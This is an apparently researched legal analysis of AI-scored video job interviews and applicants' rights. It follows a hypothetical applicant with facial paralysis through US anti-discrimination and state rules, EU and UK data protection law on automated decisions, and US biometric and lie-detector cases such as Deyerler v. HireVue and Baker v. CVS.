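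The opinion is not law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that applicants can still sue under federal and state law. But employers can now use the opinion's arguments in court, and a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way gives those arguments some support. Ruth's claim is unaffected because the opinion excludes age discrimination from its analysis and does not discuss the ADA.

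Employers that test their tools for bias may face legal risk when they act on the results. The Office considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a company that finds a racial gap and removes the voice features to close it could be breaking the law. Removing them because a validity study shows they add nothing to the predictions would be much safer.

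In June 2026, the EEOC announced an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported a target of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines.

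The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. These reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they were never good evidence about a video tool, though they could prompt a closer look. With less help from the agency, applicants will more often have to find their own lawyers and evidence.

### State rules

States can keep or create their own rules on disparate impact, and New York and New Jersey did so recently. California, Illinois and Colorado have rules specifically for hiring software. These rules are separate from state laws on biometric data and recorded interviews.

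California's rules come closest to describing Ruth's case. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted them under existing state discrimination law, and they took effect on 1 October 2025. Their examples of automated-decision systems include software that analyses facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews. Under the rules, analysing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by disability, race, national origin or gender, and the employer may need to provide an accommodation.

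The Californian rules also help preserve evidence by requiring employers to keep the data from these systems for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. The rules define an agent to include a company that uses automated software to perform a function traditionally carried out by employers, such as screening applicants. This makes it easier to bring a claim against a vendor, though an applicant still has to prove discrimination.

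An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if it has the effect of discriminating on a protected characteristic, including disability. A claimant would not need to prove intent. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment doesn't specify how an employer can justify a tool that has a discriminatory effect, so it is unclear how much a validity study would help the employer.

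Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirement for impact assessments. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

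The remaining provisions are mostly rights to information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software if its output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Ruth's score would qualify even if a recruiter had pressed the button to reject her. The bill does not cover software that only presents recordings for people to watch. It is still much broader than New York City's Local Law 144, which an employer can avoid by treating the score as one factor among several.

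The employer would have to tell Ruth in advance that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and tell her how to find out the product's name, its developer and the types of data it used. She could then ask for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The reviewer would have to consider the available primary evidence, presumably including her video, and not simply defer to the score. But the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejects thousands of people may say that offering them reviews isn't commercially reasonable.

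Ruth could also ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data, but not to scores or predictions. A deaf applicant might use this right to correct a bad transcript. It would not help Ruth, because the software measured her lips correctly.

If Ruth sued for discrimination under existing state law, the court would divide liability between the vendor and the employer according to fault. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) adds that a vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended or marketed, and that contracts generally can't shift liability between them. The new law itself gives her no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says the 60-day requirement will end in 2030.

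## Data protection duties and rights in the EU and the UK

Ruth, the hypothetical applicant rejected because facial paralysis limits the movement of her lips, can find out more without suing. Data protection law lets her ask the employer for her own data, whether or not anyone discriminated against her. It also imposes duties on the employer from before she records anything until the employer deletes the recording.

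The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and loosened parts of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UK's regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

Both laws cover Ruth's score as well as her recording. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the trainee's personal data.

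### The lawful basis

An employer needs a lawful basis, meaning one of the reasons the GDPR accepts for using personal data. For scored interviews, the realistic options are consent, contract and legitimate interests.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and an applicant who thinks that refusing will cost her the job is not choosing freely. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report on how employers automate hiring, describes an employer that relied on consent for its online assessments without explaining what data they collected (chapter *Lawful basis*). Anyone who refused had to give a reason by email, and the recruitment team then rang to ask about it. The ICO considered this consent invalid.

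Hirevue's consent page, which offers a human rating instead, comes closer to the ICO's standard. The ICO accepts that consent may work if applicants have a clear alternative that does not disadvantage them. An employer relying on consent would have to make sure that recruiters treat applicants who refuse as well as those who agree, and applicants would have to believe this.

The ICO thinks the contract basis rarely fits an interview, because the employer will sign a contract with only a few of the people it assesses and does not yet know which. The ICO prefers the legitimate interests basis. To use it, the employer has to identify a genuine interest, such as handling 300 applications, show that it needs the data for this purpose, and check that the effect on applicants does not outweigh the benefit.

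Most of the employers the ICO spoke to relied on consent or contract as a lawful basis. One named different combinations of bases in its privacy policy, its recruitment notice and its internal records, so an applicant could not have worked out which applied.

### What the employer has to do before the interview

The employer must tell applicants why it is collecting their data, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. If software alone will make the decision, the employer must also explain the logic and the likely consequences. According to the ICO's draft guidance *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, which the regulator is now revising, the explanation must include the criteria for selecting or rejecting people but need not include the source code.

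Many employers give applicants much less information. The ICO says in *Key findings*, another chapter of its 2026 report, that notices often described the tools only in general terms or referred applicants to another company's privacy policy.

The employer must also follow the principle of data minimisation by using no more data than the purpose requires. Adding voice and image to the words barely improved the predictions in Booth and colleagues' experiment, and an employer with similar results would struggle to explain why it needs to measure faces. If it scores only the words, it may not need video.

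The employer must address these questions in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The ICO's draft guidance requires one whenever software makes or supports recruitment decisions. The assessment covers how the employer will use the data, whether that use is necessary and proportionate, the risks to applicants and how the employer will reduce them.

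To do a good assessment, Ruth's employer would have had to examine what happens to the score when someone's face moves less than average. The ICO found that some employers had not completed an assessment, and that many of the assessments it read lacked required content.

### The split between employer and vendor

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The employer is normally the controller of an interview recording, and the vendor is its processor. The employer remains responsible even if it bought the software. According to the ICO, an employer that did not build the software still has to understand how it affects applicants' data and whether it puts them at risk.

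A vendor can choose the programming language or how to store the data and still be a processor. It may become a controller if it decides what the model predicts or which data the model learns from. If the vendor uses Ruth's recording for anything beyond the employer's instructions, such as improving a product it sells to others, it becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own lawful basis, and Ruth has a right to know about that use.

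### Whether facial analysis uses special category data

The GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, which include data on health and ethnic origin. An employer needs an additional justification to use them, such as the applicant's explicit consent. Biometric data fall into this category only when they are processed to identify someone.

The GDPR's definition of biometric data is also narrow. It covers only data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. An ordinary video file does not meet this definition, even if the face in it is recognisable.

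| Use of the video | Biometric data? | In the special category as biometric data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recruiter watches it | No | No |
| Software matches the face to a passport photo | Yes | Yes |
| Software maps the face in detail to score expressions | Possibly | No |
| Software keeps only averages, such as lip movement | Probably not | No |

Software that checks Ruth's identity therefore faces stricter rules than software that assesses her personality. This difference makes sense if the main danger of facial data is that organisations can use it to track people. It makes less sense in an interview, where the employer already knows who Ruth is and the harm comes from what the software infers about her.

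Facial analysis may still involve special category data if it reveals something about health or ethnic origin. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation, so data can be sensitive because of what people can deduce from them. A broad reading of the ruling could cover almost every interview video, since skin colour suggests ethnic origin and glasses suggest poor eyesight.

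The ICO's general guidance takes a narrower view. An inference about health or ethnicity counts as special category data if an organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty, or if it uses the inference to treat someone differently. An employer whose software labels a candidate as depressed would struggle to deny that it uses health data. Ruth's case is less clear. Her lip movement is so limited that anyone who watched the video might notice the paralysis, but the employer would reply that nobody watched it and that the software did not check for a medical condition. The Court of Justice has not ruled on interview software, so the question remains open.

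Even if facial analysis falls outside the special category, an employer must use personal data fairly and keep it accurate. In October 2022, the ICO warned organisations to assess the risks of emotion analysis before using it. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever." The ICO had not yet seen emotion analysis that satisfied data protection law, and was concerned about discrimination.

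In its 2026 report, the ICO found no employer using emotion detection in video interviews. It did find tools that evaluated the language and tone of applicants' speech to predict their personality types. Employers took part voluntarily, so those with more controversial tools may have been less willing to discuss them.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions with legal or similarly significant effects taken without meaningful human involvement. Rejecting a job applicant normally has such an effect. The employer may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, the law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant must be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a person review it.

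In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. If that were right, only the lender would have to explain the score, even though it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

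SCHUFA produces credit scores for its own business, so it is a controller, but a vendor of interview software usually works on the employer's instructions. In that case, the employer would be responsible for both the score and the rejection. The ruling still helps Ruth because it means that a recruiter who clicks "reject" has not necessarily made the decision. British courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

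The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, also interprets "decision" broadly. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), it accepts that even an online platform's choice of what to show a user may be a decision if the consequences are serious. Putting Ruth near the bottom of a list of applicants has more obvious consequences.

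Suppose a recruiter has 300 applicants, watches the videos of the 100 that the software scored highest, and invites 20 of them to a live interview. She has made real decisions about those 100, but the software has decided the outcome for the other 200, even if she presses the button that rejects them.

The ICO reached the same conclusion about a similar example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them, so those rejections are solely automated. In Hirevue's three-tier example, rejections of applicants in the bottom tier also risk being solely automated.

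Hirevue stresses that the employer sets the thresholds. But according to the ICO, helping to configure a scoring model is not enough human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides on a particular applicant. The ICO makes an exception for simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has the right to work in the UK, because the software does not evaluate the person. A cut-off of 4.85 is also a fixed rule, but it is applied to a score that is itself an evaluation of the applicant.

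To avoid solely automated decisions, the employer would have to involve someone properly in each of the other 200 cases. Watching the recordings, at half an hour each, would take 100 hours. Reading transcripts of the answers would be quicker. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter goes through everyone's scores and responses, and can also consider their CVs. Using transcripts could help Ruth, because they do not show her face. It would help a deaf applicant less if the transcript were wrong.

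In its *Introduction* to the 2026 report, the ICO says that it contacted 37 employers, most of which thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of respondents automated rejections entirely.

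### The UK's looser rules

Since 5 February 2026, UK employers no longer need one of the three Article 22 exceptions for most automated decisions. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, they can use almost any lawful basis, including legitimate interests, as long as they tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and arrange for a person to review it if they ask. A UK employer can therefore let software reject an applicant and offer a review afterwards, while an employer in France still needs one of the exceptions first.

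The stricter UK rules still apply if the decision relies on special category data, so it matters even more than before whether facial analysis reveals Ruth's health. If it does, the employer would probably need her explicit consent, and it is doubtful that she could give it freely.

There is also disagreement about how much protection the EU's exceptions provide. In 2017 guidelines, European regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automated decisions to draw up a shortlist before entering into a contract. The ICO takes a stricter view of the contract basis. An employer with 300 applications would have a weaker case for needing automation.

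The UK's approach depends on people challenging bad decisions. In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, a company uses software that is 99.9% accurate to check 20,000 applications against its minimum criteria, and wrongly rejects about 20 suitable people. One of them can challenge the decision by pointing to the qualification that the software missed.

Interview scores are far less accurate, and people have less evidence to challenge them with. Suppose 300 people apply, half of whom would be above-average performers, and the employer advances the top 100. If scores and performance follow bell curves with a correlation of .24, the average in Liff and colleagues' data, the employer would reject about 90 of the 150 above-average performers. Even a perfect test would reject 50 of them, because there are only 100 places. But the other 40 would have little evidence to show if the software had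 rated their adaptability too low.

The ICO has consulted on new guidance covering these rules. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, says the final version is due later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### The right to an explanation

Ruth can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the employer normally has a month to respond. If software alone rejected her, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

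The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the ruling as a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results. A company must explain which of a person's data it used and how, in a way the person can understand. Giving a complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

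This kind of explanation would give Ruth the evidence she lacked for her discrimination claim. The employer could tell her how many points she lost for limited lip movement, and that she would have advanced with average movement. A model based on embeddings is harder to explain, but the vendor could change one part of the recording at a time and rescore it, as the journalists did with Retorio's software.

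If a recruiter properly considered Ruth's application, she could still get her recording and score, but she might not be entitled to an explanation of the model. The UK GDPR also uses the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the 2025 ruling does not bind British courts.

In 2020, during the pandemic, the cosmetics company MAC, which Estée Lauder owns, told three make-up artists in the UK to reapply for their own jobs. The process included a video interview assessed by Hirevue's software. All three lost their jobs, and they said they never got an adequate explanation of how the software had assessed them. One of them, Anthea Mairoudhiou, told BBC Worklife that she had done well in the skills evaluation but that the software had given her a poor score for body language.

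They settled out of court, so no judge decided whether the explanation was good enough or whether the software had in effect made the decision. The employer also considered past performance, so the interview may not have been decisive. It is also unclear whether the software analysed their faces, because Hirevue dropped facial analysis only from new assessments that year. An employer can avoid this uncertainty by confirming, before it uses any scores, that the vendor will break down each one.

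### Keeping and reusing the recording

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping interview recordings. The employer has to decide how long it needs them, delete them after that, and make sure the vendor deletes its copies too. A rejected applicant usually has only a few months to bring a discrimination claim. The employer can easily justify keeping the recording for that long, since deleting it sooner could destroy evidence that either side needs. It is much harder to justify keeping it for years in case another job comes up, unless the applicant agrees.

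Vendors often want recordings to train their models. Removing the applicant's name does not make a video anonymous, because her face and voice can still identify her. Deleting the video later may not affect a model already trained on it. In a simple scoring formula, only the weights remain, and nobody could reconstruct Ruth's interview from them. In December 2024, the EDPB took the view that whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from it. Extraction is a greater concern with large generative models.

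Training on more recordings can also benefit applicants. A model trained on recordings of more people with facial paralysis might assess Ruth more fairly, and a vendor can't check for bias against people with the condition without knowing who has it. Data minimisation does not rule out using personal data for training or bias checks, but the vendor has to show that it needs the data and protect them properly.

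Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and providers of recruitment tools, with their consent, and found that some had collected this kind of information badly. BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools inferred people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO considered these inferences too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and found that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the applicant's knowledge. Some tools also let recruiters filter out people with particular protected characteristics.

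Other tools collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* also mentions a lack of accuracy testing, though the auditors found good practice in several areas. They made 296 recommendations, and according to the ICO (2024), the companies accepted or partially accepted all of them.

The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. They therefore provide little evidence about facial analysis or the newest AI interviewers.

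### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer in the EU could then argue that it needs software to reject applicants even though its recruiters could watch the videos. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and human review a formality.

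The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has considered a more limited change. Its explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026) describes a compromise that would keep Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions but include the clarification about contracts. The compromise would make EU law somewhat more like the UK's, though an employer would still need one of the exceptions.

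Another proposal could affect Ruth more directly. According to EDRi, the Commission's text would let an organisation refuse, delay or charge for some access requests, including because the person's purpose was not exclusively data protection. Ruth wants her score partly to decide whether to bring a discrimination claim, so an employer might refuse her request on that ground. Turki reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The proposal's supporters can reply that some people make excessive requests to put pressure on a company.

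The Commission also wants to relax the duty to tell people how their data is used. Under a Council compromise described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, this relaxation would not apply in employment. If that exception covers recruitment, employers would still have to give applicants full notice.

The April note would allow special category data in AI training only when the data are incidental and the developer did not intend to use them. This might help a vendor whose training videos happen to reveal some applicants' health, but not one that deliberately collects health data.

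None of these changes is law. The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

### Enforcement

Regulators can impose large fines under the existing rules. In October 2026, the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* described a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and they earned nothing from Uber while blocked. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

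The fine is a poor guide to what an employer might pay over a video score, because losing access to paid work is a more immediate harm than missing an interview. But the case shows that regulators will apply Article 22 to decisions about work.

On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National regulators that join will look at how employers use automated screening tools and whether applicants can access their data.

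## United States laws on biometric data, video interviews and lie detection

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. Congress has regulated particular kinds of data, such as health and credit records, and left most of the rest to the states. Around twenty states have general privacy laws, but nearly all exclude job applicants, with California's the main exception. The Federal Trade Commission took no known action on EPIC's complaint about Hirevue, and applicants can't sue under the statute the commission enforces. An applicant's rights over a scored video therefore depend on where the job is and what the software measured.

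### Illinois's video interview law

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since January 2020. It covers employers that use AI to analyse video interviews they ask applicants for Illinois-based jobs to record. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI to assess their fitness for the job, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent.

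If Ruth had applied for a job in Illinois, the employer would have had to tell her that the software evaluates facial expressions. That might have prompted her to disclose her facial paralysis and ask for an adjustment. But it would not have had to tell her that limited lip movement lowers the score. If she had refused consent, the employer could not have used the AI to evaluate her, but the Act would not have required it to interview her another way.

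The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. If an applicant asks for deletion, the employer has 30 days to delete the video and tell everyone else who has a copy to delete theirs, including any backups. Deletion can hurt an applicant's discrimination claim, because the video may be her best evidence.

Since 2022, employers that rely solely on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview have also had to record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who get one, those who don't, and those they hire. They must send the figures each year to a state department, which checks them for racial bias. An employer can avoid these duties by having recruiters consider something besides the AI's output. The figures also leave out disability, so they could not reveal a problem like Ruth's.

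The Act's main weakness is enforcement. It sets no penalty, names no agency to enforce it and gives applicants no express right to sue. This is probably why applicants in Illinois have relied on an older law instead.

### Illinois's biometric law

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 applies to private companies that collect fingerprints, eye scans, voiceprints, or scans of hand or face geometry. A company must publish a policy on how long it keeps such data. Before collecting any, it must tell the person in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data and generally needs consent to disclose them. An employer can make signing the release a condition of employment, which leaves applicants little choice about signing.

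Unlike the video interview law, BIPA lets people sue. They can claim legal fees, plus $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if higher. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

The same court held in 2023 that a new claim arises each time a company scans someone without consent. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. If software negligently scans an applicant's face in each of six answers, she can now claim $1,000 rather than up to $6,000. A vendor that did this to 10,000 applicants would still face claims of $10 million. The amendment also confirmed that people can sign the release electronically, which makes it easier for vendors of online interviews to comply.

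BIPA protects facial data more broadly than the GDPR's special category in one respect, because it requires a release for a scan of face geometry whatever the scan's purpose. Companies often argue that the law covers only scans that can identify a person, and a federal appeals court in California accepted this argument in a 2024 case against Meta.

*The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a later case against Meta about voices, which a federal court in California refused to end before trial. The firm concludes that companies risk liability if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it that way. By the same reasoning, a detailed map of Ruth's face could count as a scan of face geometry, while an average of her lip movement probably could not. But some software has to make the map to calculate the average, so deleting the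 map afterwards might not be enough to avoid liability.

### Deyerler v. HireVue

The main test of BIPA in video interviews began on 27 January 2022, when Kristen Deyerler filed *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022) in a Chicago court. The case moved to federal court, and five other applicants joined her. They alleged that HireVue had collected their facial geometry without consent, published no policy on how long it kept the data, profited from the data and passed it to storage companies.

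In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), HireVue argued that the video interview law replaced BIPA for video interviews because it was more specific. Under that reading, applicants could not have enforced BIPA over video interviews, and they probably could not have enforced the newer law either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument. Judge Jeremy Daniel found nothing in the newer law to suggest that the legislature wanted to limit BIPA, and considered that a company could have duties under both.

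Daniel allowed the claims about consent, the missing policy and disclosure to proceed. He dismissed the claim about profit because selling software to employers is not selling applicants' data. Hirevue also argued that BIPA's exemption for financial institutions covered it because it worked for a health insurer, but Daniel left that question for later.

At this stage, a judge assumes the applicants' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Hirevue scanned anyone's face. A former Hirevue executive, Richard Simmons, had declared that most customers did not use the company's scoring add-on, and that only one of the six applicants, Max Ellithorpe, had been interviewed with it. Daniel could consider this when deciding whether an Illinois court had power over a Utah company, but not whether the claims were adequate. If Simmons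 was right, the other five would have struggled to prove their claims later.

The applicants revised their complaint, which eventually covered voices as well as faces, and Judge Daniel again refused to dismiss it. On 20 January 2026, the two sides jointly filed to end the case, Bloomberg Law reported. Such filings sometimes follow a private settlement, so this one doesn't show which side had the stronger case. Daniel's view that both laws can apply to the same interview remains useful to applicants, though other judges don't have to follow it.

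### Maryland's consent rule

Maryland has had a much narrower rule since October 2020. An employer may not use a facial recognition service to create a facial template during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. A facial template is a machine-readable pattern of facial features extracted from an image. The waiver must state the applicant's name, the interview date, that she consents to facial recognition, and whether she has read the waiver.

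The rule clearly applies if software creates a facial template during the interview to check that the right person is answering. Whether it applies to software that scores expressions is less clear. Such software may map the face in a similar way, but the law defines a facial recognition service as technology used to recognise people or track them persistently across images, and a vendor would say that its software does neither. The rule sets no specific penalty and gives applicants no express right to sue, so a court may never have to decide whether it covers expression scoring.

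### California's privacy rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers personal information in general, not just data about faces or voices, and has applied fully to job applicants since 2023. It applies to companies that do business in California and either have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or handle large amounts of personal data. Applicants can ask what information a company holds about them and, with exceptions, have it corrected or deleted.

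California's privacy agency has added regulations on automated decisions, separate from the state's civil rights rules on hiring software. The agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but employers already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Those duties apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, an employer needs someone who understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off score without human review would therefore be covered, much as it would under the ICO's approach in the UK.

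A covered employer must explain before the interview what the software is for and how it works. Applicants can ask afterwards about the software's logic and how the employer used the result in their case. They can also opt out of the automated decision, with two large exceptions. The employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

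Employers may think the second exception covers most interview software. Ruth could reply that a score lowered by facial paralysis does not measure ability to do the job. But she would have to take this argument to the privacy agency or the attorney general, because applicants can sue under this law only over certain data breaches.

Connecticut has joined the states that require employers to disclose some uses of AI, and Massachusetts may be next, according to Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026).

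### Baker v. CVS Health

Applicants have used a Massachusetts law against video interviews, although legislators wrote it with polygraphs in mind. The law bans employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Its definition covers any device or written examination used for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception", verifying truthfulness or giving an opinion on someone's honesty. Because of the word "purporting", a device can be an illegal lie detector even if it can't detect lies. A 1988 federal law also bans most private employers from using lie detectors, but it covers polygraphs and similar devices, not written tests.

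Massachusetts also requires every job application to include a notice about the state's lie detector ban. Kokodis and Melnick write in *Massachusetts Employers* that this requirement dates from 1986 but that claims were rare until 2023. According to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*, applicants can sue for at least $500 per violation, three times any lost wages, and legal fees.

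Brendan Baker, of Milton, Massachusetts, applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply-chain job around January 2021. The online application did not include the notice. CVS gave him a Hirevue interview and did not hire him. The Boston Globe's *A Milton resident's lawsuit against CVS raises questions* (2023) reported that he sued CVS in a state court in April 2023. The case later moved to federal court. He did not sue Hirevue, because the ban applies to employers and their agents.

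Baker's complaint in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023) relied mostly on how Hirevue had described its product. He had no CVS document showing that the company wanted to catch liars. Hirevue had said in a blog post that video interviewing could help employers "scale your lie detection, screen out embellishers". On another page, it described a conscientious employee as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor". A Hirevue patent listed honesty and integrity among many competencies that a digital interview might cover.

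The complaint also lists questions that candidates "can be asked", such as what they would do if they saw someone cheating on a test, but it does not allege that CVS asked Baker any particular one. Baker's lawyers alleged that Hirevue sent the videos to Affectiva, whose software tracked expressions such as smirks and contempt. Their sources included slides from a 2016 event. Baker applied after Hirevue had dropped visual analysis from new assessments, so the software may not have analysed his face. However, the legal definition doesn't require facial analysis.

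CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, not to decide whether the interview was a lie detector test. It argued that applicants could not sue over the notice and that its absence had not harmed Baker. On 16 February 2024, Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in the ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*. The statute lets people sue over any violation of the subsection that contains the notice requirement. Baker also said he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test. He would not have learned that from the notice, but Saris thought the notice would have made him look at the interview more critically.

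She added that applicants who had never taken the interview might be in a different position. This mattered because Baker wanted to represent everyone who had applied for a CVS job in Massachusetts, a group his lawyers estimated to be in the thousands. If 5,000 applicants each claimed $500 for the two missing sentences, the total would be $2.5 million.

CVS and Baker told the court on 17 July 2024 that they had reached a tentative settlement. The notice gave no details of any payment or change in CVS's practices (Legal Dive, 2024). No court therefore decided whether Hirevue's analysis was a lie detector test, or even whether Baker had alleged enough to support that claim.

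### Whose description of the software counts

The same question came up when Mozart Saint Cyr sued JPMorgan over a Hirevue interview, and this time the employer challenged the lie detector claim directly. Judge Brian Murphy dismissed it on 22 October 2025. He reasoned, as quoted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), that almost anything could be a lie detector if an employer used it as one, even an IQ test given in the belief that people with certain scores are dishonest. Hirevue's marketing therefore mattered only if it made it plausible that JPMorgan had used the interview to judge honesty. He found that it did not, because employers can use these interviews for many lawful purposes.

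Murphy's reading makes sense for software that employers can configure in many ways. It also leaves applicants with a common problem, which is that the employer holds the best evidence of why it used the software. Saint Cyr appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2026) heard the case on 28 July. The judges appeared doubtful that the tool was a lie detector, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*. No decision is publicly known.

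Applicants have done better when the employer itself mentioned deception. In February 2026, a judge let Justin Korn sue Amazon over a test of working style that did not involve video. According to HR Dive, Amazon had told applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses" and that suspicious behaviour such as fabrication could affect their applications. Two weeks earlier, another applicant had lost a similar case against AT&T. The judge in that case did not accept that telling people to answer honestly turns an assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*).

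Vendors' marketing still creates a risk for employers. *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* (Fisher Phillips) advises them to avoid vendors that promise "honesty scoring" or "deception detection", and to record what they use each tool for. It also recommends adding the notice, which costs almost nothing. Murphy sent Saint Cyr's claim about the missing notice to a state court instead of rejecting it, so employers can still face such claims there, though it is uncertain whether the claims would succeed. *4 Mass. Rulings You May Have Missed In November* (Manganis, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed a batch of notice cases against retailers in November 2025.

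### Scoring only the transcript

Most of these laws fit facial analysis better than they fit Hirevue's current method of scoring only the transcript.

| Law | Does it cover scoring of the transcript alone? | Can applicants sue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois video interview law | Unclear | No express right |
| Illinois BIPA | No, unless the software also makes a voiceprint or face scan | Yes |
| Maryland's consent rule | No | No express right |
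| California's privacy rules | Yes, if the score replaces a human decision | Only over some data breaches |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | Yes, if the employer uses the score to judge honesty | Yes |
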